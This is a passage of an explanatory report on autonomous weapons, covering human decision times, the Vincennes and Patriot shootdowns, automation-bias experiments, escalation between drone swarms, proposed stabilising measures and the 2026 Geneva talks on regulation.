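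| Supersonic anti-ship missile | 25 km | 900 m/s | 5 km | 17 s | 7 s |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 100 km | 1,500 m/s | 15 km | 42 s | 32 s |
| Subsonic anti-ship missile | 25 km | 300 m/s | 5 km | 62 s | 52 s |
| Long-range attack drone | 15 km | 50 m/s | 3 km | 200 s | 190 s |

In this example, interceptor missiles fly at 1,000 metres a second, an interceptor drone flies at 80 metres a second, and a gun's bullets arrive almost at once. A ship sees the anti-ship missiles late because they fly so close to the water that the horizon hides them at first. For comparison, an American missile crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

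A person who needs ten seconds to read a screen and press a button can approve a shot at the subsonic missile but not at the supersonic one. If ten subsonic missiles arrive together, he has time to approve shots at only five. Against a long-range drone, he has time to telephone a superior.

An operator can sometimes veto a shot after it has been fired. The ship's interceptor reaches its target in five seconds, too soon for anyone to reconsider. The interceptor drone takes nearly 40 seconds, so an operator with a working radio link could still turn it away.

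### Approval, supervision and advance limits

A weapon that needs an operator's approval for each shot does not fire if the operator hesitates or loses contact, but hesitation lets the shot go ahead if the weapon fires unless the operator stops it. A force can also set limits beforehand, such as an area or a type of target, and let the machine fight within them.

Air defence crews already combine these methods. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that American warships have an automatic mode for missile attacks. Once people switch it on, the machine detects and shoots down threats by itself. The crew therefore makes its main decision before the attack, when it may have hours to think. Scharre added that forces have seldom used such modes in combat, so there is little experience to judge them by.

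Limits set in advance don't depend on a person's reaction time, but they work only for situations that someone foresaw. A ship's crew could restrict automatic fire to objects approaching at more than 250 metres a second. This would spare most airliners but let every slow attack drone through.

Supervision is most useful when a fight grows over several rounds. In the strait example, where the replies doubled every five seconds, the exchange would end with 15 drones launched if the side due to reply held its fire after 15 seconds, and with 127 if it did so only after 30 seconds. One supervisor can end the exchange without the enemy's help, but he has to order the halt while enemy drones are flying towards him.

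Scharre suggested putting humans into battle networks as "fail-safes". Gubrud doubted that people would fulfil this role. He replied in an essay for IEEE Spectrum that it is asking a lot of them to stay calm when machines report an attack, and that the weapons might already be fighting by the time anyone recognised a false alarm.

One supervisor may also have too many machines to watch. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article about drones that accompany fighter aircraft, warns that a pilot rushing through a list of suggested targets could overlook a wrongly labelled civilian aircraft. If a system proposes 30 targets a minute and each check takes ten seconds, the pilot can examine only one in five.

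### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The cruiser shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard. This incident first made Gubrud want to ban autonomous weapons.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. Its data showed an aircraft flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them at high speed. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired, which hit the airliner nine miles away, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported.

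Rogers probably could not see the contradiction. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported that the large screens he was likely watching did not show speed or altitude. Radar operators had that information on their own displays and would have had to tell him.

The inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, blamed human error and found that Aegis had worked. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior officer, said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed to show that the aircraft had not come to join the fight (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The defence secretary approved the findings and withdrew an administrative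 censure, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that he also promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. The promise to change the displays suggests that a system can work as designed and still present its information badly.

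A later account makes the Aegis design look worse. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* says that Aegis had merged the airliner's track with one from another American ship, changed its number from 4474 to 4131, and then given 4474 to a US Navy jet descending far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. An airport's history page is a weak source, but its account would explain how a crew could report a climbing airliner as a descending fighter.

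According to newspaper reports, the inquiry found that Aegis held accurate data on the aircraft's height and speed, and that the crew misread them. The crew neither trusted the system too much, as Gubrud thought, nor knowingly overruled it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the case as one of people rejecting a correct machine, and says that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, which goes further than the reported findings.

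The timing does not fit Gubrud's premise well. Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, nearly as long as Colonel Odom thought he had left during the alarm of October 1979. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later wrote that he had watched the same aircraft and judged it harmless. Rogers had enough time to check the altitude, but he was in a gunfight and relied on a report that was wrong. More time would have helped him only if someone had used it to check the altitude.

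### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft in either a semi-automatic or an automatic mode. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on it from the late 1970s, wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that it was one of the first US weapons in combat that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight.

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had orders to defend against ballistic missiles and to protect themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. On 22 March 2003, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. The crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft as friendly, and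 found that the crew had followed procedure.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew was present and had not intended to fire yet.

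Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired first to preempt a possible launch, disabling the battery with a radar-seeking missile. Nobody was hurt (Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*). Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon official, said the pilot had done the right thing and might have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one.

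The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated all three incidents. It often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it identified several shortcomings. The identification equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries also received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

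This procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced only nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had misclassified one of these flights in every 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board found that Patriot intercepted eight of the nine missiles and probably intercepted the ninth.

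The board recommended more oversight and control by operators. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive also advised crews to run the system manually (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). Manual operation alone would not have saved the Tornado, because a crew with a minute to decide and no second source of information has little reason to doubt what its screen shows. The American officers who recognised false alarms in 1979 and 1980 could check their screens against separate sensors.

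### Do people defer to the machine?

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, can make a human check almost worthless. Suppose a machine wrongly proposes firing at one in 1,000 harmless aircraft, and a person judging independently would approve 10 percent of these mistakes. Together they would fire at one harmless aircraft in 10,000. If the person automatically agrees with the machine in 80 percent of cases and judges the rest independently, they would fire at about one in 1,200.

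The newest experiments found less deference than this example assumes. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close replica of an AI system for choosing military targets. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), its two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or distrust of a machine's advice. In the researchers' account of what appears to be the same study, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if a strike could do much collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, but warned that this was a single study.

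Those participants were deciding whether to attack, and a person can refuse to carry out such an attack without endangering themselves. An air defence crew that wrongly refuses to fire may die, so its members have a stronger reason to accept a warning.

Kahn and colleagues tested a task closer to air defence. They showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, ten pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the task in 2022. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9 percent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right.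 For trials in which it was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is a doubtful measure of distrust, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

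Earlier studies differ on automation bias, partly because they used different tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. It was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference when people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty. Participants usually reversed their decisions when the AI disagreed, even though it disagreed at random, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percent.

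The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after 20 percent of the AI's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so these rates measure its influence on people's answers, not their error rate.

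Training, and evidence they can check for themselves, seem to protect people best. In the easier rounds, the cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. A Patriot crew looking at a dot on a screen was in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants. None of these experiments put anyone in danger.

Fatigue is also a problem for a supervisor who watches a quiet border for weeks. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, found that tired people became more confident in their false alarms. Their ability to detect threats with the machine's help did not decline, which is a point in favour of automation.

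### The pressure to delegate

Human approval slows a force's response in combat, and the length of the delay depends on how the force organises approval. Suppose an attacking swarm destroys one drone a second and a person needs eight seconds to approve a reply. If he approves the whole defence once, his side loses eight drones before it responds. If he has to approve 100 shots one after another, he needs more than 13 minutes, and the battle is over long before he finishes. This gives a commander a strong reason to give up approval of each shot, but much less reason to give up the first approval.

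Robert Work, the American deputy defence secretary Gubrud quoted in 2016, expected competition to increase the pressure. Scharre recalls Work asking how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made decisions faster but badly. Scharre likes the idea of a speed limit on warfare but doesn't know how anyone would impose one.

Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, while AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him and reports that the Army's Maven Smart System let 20 people do targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the war against Iran, as American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

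A person can still make the final decision but have very little time for it. An officer who reviews 50 proposed targets in an eight-hour day has about ten minutes for each. If software proposes 1,000, the officer has about 30 seconds for each. War on the Rocks warned in January 2026 that such workflows can remove options before a commander knows there was a choice, and blamed institutions that value speed over deliberation. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, adds that recommendations nobody can explain may bias a commander towards acting.

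Governments might also delegate to machines to make their threats more frightening, as Horowitz and colleagues suggested in 2019. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public about imagined Russian nuclear threats. They report some inconsistent evidence that people take a threat more seriously if a machine would carry it out.

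### When speed leaves room for judgement

Horowitz's point that faster detection could give people more time to think holds when the deadline is the arrival of the enemy's weapon. If software cut detection and classification of the subsonic anti-ship missile from ten seconds to two, the captain would have 60 seconds to decide instead of 52. The gain is larger for long-range missiles, which take many minutes to arrive.

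A force loses the extra time if it uses it for something else. In a planned campaign, commanders can use faster processing to attack more targets, as the use of Maven in Iran suggests. When two swarms fight, an opponent's faster decisions can shorten the time again. Horowitz also acknowledges that speed itself makes people more likely to rely on snap judgements.

Machines may also avoid some errors that frightened crews make. The Vincennes's crew reported that a climbing aircraft was diving, but a program reading the ship's own radar data would have recorded the climb, even during the fight with the gunboats. It might still have fired, since a fighter can climb too. The Patriot cases favour human checks on the machine, because its classification was wrong and people needed a reason to doubt it. Automation therefore helps most when the data are good and stress is the main danger, and human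 judgement when the data may be wrong and the person has another way to check them.

A government can also let machines fight at high speed while giving its leaders time to decide whether to go to war. This works well for weapons that can hit only incoming missiles and drones. If both sides of the strait automated their interceptors but required a minister's approval for any attack on the other coast, a false alarm would waste some interceptors without striking the other side, and ministers could take a day to discuss it.

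The separation fails if the fast weapons can also strike back. A minister who learns of the exchange in the strait after half a minute has to respond to 127 launches that he did not order. He can still refuse to go to war, as governments did after many earlier clashes. But the enemy's minister, who may have lost a crewed ship by then, has to make the same choice.

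## Rules and design measures proposed to keep confrontations stable

Officers, scholars and campaigners have proposed ways to prevent runaway exchanges like the one in the strait, or end them sooner. A government can adopt some of these measures alone, but others need the agreement of an opponent who may cheat.

| Measure | Main effect | Can one side adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed forces | Reduces the gain from striking first | Yes |
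| Separation and limits on numbers | Gives more time to check a warning | Only for its own drones |
| Circuit breakers | Limit an exchange so that people can step in | Yes, at some risk |
| Hotlines | Help leaders find out what happened | No |
| Incidents agreement | Lowers response gains and prevents misreadings | Partly, by declaring its own rules |
| Limits near nuclear forces | Make it less likely that a clash turns nuclear | Only for its own weapons |
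| Required human control | Lets a person interrupt | Yes, but its replies become slower |
| Ban | Removes the weapons from both sides | No, because the other side's weapons remain |

### Dispersal

Hiding and scattering a force makes a first strike against it less rewarding. This works without an agreement that the enemy could break, so the enemy can only respond by searching harder.

Waiting until a crisis to disperse a force may provoke the attack that dispersal is meant to protect against. Suppose a government keeps 100 drones on an open airfield and plans to scatter them when a crisis begins, which takes an hour. A rival watching by satellite knows that a strike now would destroy 60 drones and a strike in an hour only 20, so it has a reason to attack at once. It may also think that the trucks leaving the airfield are part of preparations for an attack. Permanent dispersal avoids both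 problems, but the government then has to guard and maintain 200 sheds instead of one base.

Scattered units are harder to control because a crew in a remote shed may lose contact with headquarters, so the government has to decide beforehand whether that crew may act alone. Concealment also hinders arms control, because a government that relies on hidden drones will not want foreign inspectors to count them.

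### Distance and numbers

A buffer zone gives each side time to look again before an attack could arrive. Drones flying at 50 metres a second need three minutes to cross nine kilometres. A missile flying at 500 metres a second crosses the same distance in 18 seconds, so three minutes' warning of missiles would require a zone 90 kilometres wide, wider than many straits.

Software may not use this extra time. Radar can detect a launch nine kilometres away almost immediately, and a program that replies to every launch within five seconds will still do so. Distance allows a slower reply but leaves the response gains unchanged, so engineers have to write the slower reply into the program.

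Enemies have kept such zones for decades. The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea is four kilometres wide. Israel and Syria agreed in 1974 to put a strip patrolled by UN observers between their armies and to limit the tanks and guns on either side. The strip kept the armies apart for fifty years, until Israeli troops moved into it after the Syrian government fell in December 2024.

A similar rule for the strait might allow each side 20 armed drones within ten kilometres of the middle. Reinforcements from outside that area would need at least 200 seconds to reach the middle. Either side could cheat by hiding more drones on fishing boats, or by arming the permitted 20 with weapons of much longer range than the negotiators had assumed. One side could also pull back without an agreement, but that would leave the middle of the strait to its rival.

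Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), suggested barring autonomous systems from some areas, such as a demilitarised zone or waters that two states claim. They acknowledged that clashes are most likely where governments disagree about ownership, and that staying out can look like giving up a claim. They thought the idea would work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have some arrangement for avoiding incidents.

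### Circuit breakers and hotlines

The May 2010 trading pause in E-mini futures stopped every trader at once because all orders passed through a computer the exchange controlled. Traders had to accept the exchange's rules, and the exchange could punish a firm that broke them. No one has this authority over two rival states. They can fly their drones without anyone's permission, and no outsider can switch the drones off or fine a government for firing during a halt.

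A military halt with a known trigger could cause a rush to attack before it takes effect. If both sides know that firing stops after twenty losses, each will want to use its best weapons before the twentieth. A badly designed trading halt that China introduced in January 2016 created a similar incentive. It stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall, so investors who feared being trapped had a reason to sell before the limit. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule within a week.

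A state can still install a circuit breaker in its own force. Suppose each side in the strait stops after launching ten drones until an officer releases the rest. The stray launch leads to replies of two, four and eight. The side that sent two and eight has then reached its limit, and the other side, which has launched five, can send five more. The exchange ends after 20 seconds with 20 drones launched, instead of 127 after half a minute.

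A breaker is risky for a side whose opponent doesn't have one. In the same example, the other side would answer the eight drones with 16, which would arrive while the first side's software waited for an officer. Engineers can reduce the danger by letting interceptors keep shooting at incoming drones during the halt. But an enemy who discovers that ten launches trigger the halt could provoke them with decoys and send the real attack before the officer has decided what to do.

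Two states could also agree that when either sends a halt signal, both will turn their drones back for ten minutes. Each could see whether the other's drones had turned back. But either side might use the pause to reload, and an outsider who forged the signal could stop both forces. Encryption makes forgery difficult, but it doesn't prevent jamming from blocking the signal.

A hotline is most useful once a halt has begun. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that their leaders could reach each other quickly. No leader could read a message, take advice and reply within the half minute of the uncontrolled exchange. During a ten-minute halt, one government could tell the other that the first launch was a malfunction. An aggressor might say the same to gain time, so the message is more convincing if the sender's drones visibly return to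 base.

A hotline also fails if one side declines the call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Horowitz and Scharre recommended that officers also talk before anything goes wrong. A force about to send an autonomous vehicle into a contested area could explain how the vehicle would behave, and the other side could ask questions in private.

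### An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s following and harassing each other, and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at a passing ship, or to shine searchlights at its bridge. An American aircraft had shone searchlights at the bridge of the submarine B-59, according to Arkhipov's account. The agreement also provided signals for ships to announce manoeuvres, and it set up regular meetings where officers could discuss incidents. It did not limit the number of ships or weapons.

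Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, especially in the air and at sea. It would set rules for how the machines behave when they meet and could require states to share information about deployments in disputed areas. It would also give officers a way to consult each other, possibly including a hotline for incidents in progress.

The proposal also draws on European prize law, which regulated warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy trade) whose captains largely acted on their own at sea. It covered which ships a captain could attack, how he had to mark his own ship, and how he had to treat captured crews. An autonomous drone that has lost contact with its owner similarly has to follow rules made in advance.

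Such rules are easier to verify than limits on software. Horowitz and Scharre point out that other states can observe what a machine does, but nobody can inspect its program from outside. A rival can measure whether a drone stayed 500 metres away, for example, without knowing the drone's response threshold.

A rule about visible behaviour could also limit the response gain. Suppose both sides agree that a swarm may fire only when one of its drones is hit, and only one shot per hit. If six shots in ten hit, each shot leads to 0.6 shots in reply on average. The multiplier for a full exchange, *g*, is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the fighting soon dies out. Afterwards, each side could count the other's shots and complain about any extra ones.

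A state could declare part of this rule without an agreement, for example by announcing that its autonomous ships will return fire but never fire first. Horowitz and Scharre think this policy could be stable if every state adopted it. The policy would still have the weaknesses of any program that waits for a hit, such as mistaking a flat battery for an attack. Horowitz and Scharre doubt that a government could convince others of a more extreme threat, that its machines would start a war no leader could stop.

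Ideally, a state would harm itself by breaking the rules. For example, soldiers who refuse to take prisoners give the enemy a reason to fight to the death. A rule can fail when breaking it brings an advantage, as prize law did in the First World War. Submarines had to surface to follow it, which exposed them to attack, and navies turned to unrestricted submarine warfare instead.

The one-shot rule could fail in the same way. A force that answers each hit with a single shot will probably lose to one that fires everything at once. Negotiators could add an exception for large attacks, but each side would then have to trust the other's software to recognise a large attack correctly. The rule is therefore useful for accidents and minor clashes but gives little protection against an enemy who wants a war.

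Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. If opponents keep away from autonomous drones because those drones fire back automatically, an owner may put the same lights on his remotely piloted drones to protect them. Many weapons also have several modes, which even their own crews can misunderstand, as the Patriot crew did in 2003 when its battery fired in automatic mode.

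The 1972 agreement has a good reputation, but American and Chinese forces continued to have incidents after their governments signed similar agreements in 1998 and 2014. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, nevertheless proposed in 2020 that the two countries use the 1972 agreement as a model for measures that would cover military AI.

### Keeping autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces

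One proposal would require states to have people make every decision to launch their own nuclear weapons. This would prevent software from turning a clash between drones into a nuclear war by itself, though it would not stop the clash. Britain, France and the United States made this commitment in 2022. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

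A state could secretly install an automatic launch system, and outsiders would be unlikely to find it. Horowitz and Scharre think such cheating would do fairly little harm, because most states would sign an agreement only if they already intended to keep people in control. But a weaker nuclear state that fears a first strike would kill its leaders might feel safer with automatic retaliation. Giving that up might increase its temptation to strike first or to launch on a false alarm.

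Horowitz and Scharre also considered a ban on nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines and aircraft. They knew of no state that had deployed any as of 2021, which would make the ban easier to accept, but Russia's Poseidon torpedo could be an obstacle.

States could also keep autonomous weapons away from an opponent's nuclear forces, for instance by banning armed drones near missile launchers, submarine ports and warning radars. This would reduce the vulnerability that Johnson feared, but a state feels safer only if it believes its rival is complying. Compliance is difficult to check, as the trucks that carried Ukrainian drones to Russian airbases in 2025 show. Strong shelters protect bombers even if the rival cheats.

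### Human control and sealed records

If a person had to approve every attack, an exchange could hardly double in size every five seconds. But a state that adopted this rule would react more slowly, and its drones could not attack when jamming cut their radio links. Cheating would be easy because a remotely controlled drone may need only different software to attack without an operator, and inspecting the drone can't show what software it will run later.

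In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann suggested a way to check compliance. A state would keep a sealed record of each attack, including the images and other data the operator saw, the command to attack, the time, and the people responsible. It would also calculate a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from the record and give the code to an international organisation. The code reveals nothing about the record, but changing even one pixel would produce a different code. If another state questioned the attack, inspectors could ask for the record and recalculate the code to see whether the record had been altered.

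Inspectors could find violations by opening only a sample of the records. If 50 of 1,000 attacks had no human operator and the inspectors opened 50 records at random, they would have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one violation. A state might leave an illegal attack off the list, but the victim could then ask why no record of it existed.

The hash proves only that nobody changed the record after the state handed over the hash. The record may have been false from the start, because software could insert an operator's approval a second after the attack. Even an accurate record cannot show how carefully the operator considered the decision.

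Inspectors also check the records only after the fighting, which in the strait might mean weeks later, when the drones and perhaps the harbour are gone. The scheme can therefore affect the fighting only by influencing which weapons states build beforehand. A government that expects to have to prove human control has a reason to buy weapons that wait for a human command.

### A ban or modest rules

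Gubrud sees simplicity as an advantage of a ban. If neither side has autonomous weapons, the two sides do not have to agree on the weapons' response gains or thresholds. He objected to more elaborate proposals because he thought states unable to agree on a ban were unlikely to agree on complicated rules. Negotiators would have to settle distances, triggers and exceptions, and each state would favour terms that suited its own weapons.

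Supporters of limited agreements can reply that modest rules, such as staying 500 metres apart, restrict each side very little, whereas a ban takes away weapons that generals expect to need. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their ships should behave while both continued to build warships. The limits China and India agreed on for their disputed border did not prevent fighting in 2020, but Horowitz and Scharre believe they probably reduced the number of deaths, because both sides generally avoided using firearms.

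The reply is convincing for short rules about behaviour that both sides can see. Gubrud's objection is stronger against rules about hidden software, or rules that need exceptions for a real attack. A ban has a similar weakness, since a state could legally own 10,000 remotely piloted drones and keep an autonomous program ready to install on them. The state would have the most reason to install it when war seemed close.

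Many campaigners now ask for less than a complete ban on autonomous weapons. The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants to prohibit those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross also asked for a ban on systems that target people. It would let other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships.

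These limits are reasonable ways to protect civilians and surrendering soldiers, but they don't solve most of the problem Gubrud describes. Two swarms that attacked only each other and the radars behind them would obey the ICRC's restriction on targets, but their fighting could still escalate out of control. The ICRC also supports a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. A strict reading of that ban might cover two swarms whose encounter nobody can predict, but its purpose is to prevent indiscriminate attacks.

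### American policy

The United States regulates its autonomous weapons without banning them. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

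Some of the directive's requirements could help to control escalation. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator. The Pentagon must also test it against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. These requirements may have changed since the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update.

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration is not legally binding, but it commits states to test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in an unintended way. The first version also called for human control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final version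 omitted this. Each state promises to manage its own systems, but the declaration has no rules for encounters between opposing forces.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly asked the members to complete a set of elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". The word "instrument" leaves open whether the result will be a treaty.

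A group of government experts worked on these elements for three years. Its last meeting was due to end on 4 September 2026, but according to a United Nations transcript, the chair proposed to stop the clock, and delegates reached agreement overnight. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

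The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text at a meeting to prepare for the November conference. According to an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the text describes the weapons, sets out prohibitions based on the laws of war, and requires human judgement and control. It also includes measures to reduce risks during a weapon's life and to hold people accountable for its use.

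The description depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. This should make it harder to avoid the rules by calling an autonomous mode secondary. However, the chair's explanation suggests that the description may not cover a weapon sent against a particular formation that officers have identified themselves. In the strait, an officer might treat the enemy's whole swarm as one formation.

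GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the expert group produced that December, was more detailed than the final version. It asked states to limit the kinds of targets a weapon could attack autonomously, and the area, duration and number of those attacks. It also called for weapons that could be deactivated in time or could disable themselves. By September, Russia, the United States and other states had weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer mentioned design and development, ethics, or the predictability and reliability of weapons.

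According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair removed a paragraph because some states rejected the word "shall" as treaty language and he thought replacing it with "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other matters.

Turkey accepted the final text on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations and did not require constant, direct human control. It also said the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding agreement.

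### The November conference

At the preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for more time to clarify how existing law applies. China called for a next step that everyone could accept, and India favoured further discussion. Austria and South Africa wanted the conference to start negotiations. France was also willing to negotiate, but was ready to look for a compromise.

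Support for negotiations had grown by then. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members in favour in August, and Human Rights Watch reported 70, a majority, in September. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations, according to an ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding* (2026). The CCW requires consensus, so these majorities could not overrule the opponents.

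When the review conference opened on 16 November, seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites reports by Politico and NPR that Russia blocked formal talks all week and that the United States proposed five more years of work on optional guidelines. Delegates continued informally. France suggested combining binding and non-binding parts.

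The conference was due to end on 20 November but finished early the next morning. Its members agreed to work on an instrument for two more years, and the experts will report in 2028. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry welcoming this as a significant step. *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (NetNewsLedger, 2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that the members did not commit to binding rules.

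Conference president Julien Thöni said states would decide at the end of the process whether the instrument should be binding, non-binding or a mixture of both, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity.

The talks partly support both sides of the argument about modest rules. States agreed on a common set of elements even though they could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which suggests that weaker commitments are easier to accept. But they reached consensus by removing some of the most specific requirements, which fits Gubrud's objection.

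### Escalation in the Geneva text

The December 2025 draft has no provision on escalation between opposing autonomous systems, and the chair's summary of the September text mentions none. Some of the draft's limits would have helped indirectly. A cap on autonomous attacks, for example, could stop a runaway exchange in the strait. These limits were meant to let people anticipate and control a weapon's effects, as the laws of war require.

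Those laws mainly govern how armed forces fight and whom they must protect. A drone that mistakenly sinks an enemy warship during a crisis might harm no civilians, but it could still start a war. The November decision ties the new instrument to the laws of war, so the next two years of work may not deal with this danger either.

At the preparatory meeting, the United States made a proposal that comes closer to a stabilising measure. It suggested that states voluntarily share how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, and described this as a way to build confidence. The exchange could help rivals understand each other's procedures, but they still would not know how their machines will behave when the machines meet. To know that, they would need something closer to the 1972 agreement, which the two navies most likely to collide negotiated directly.
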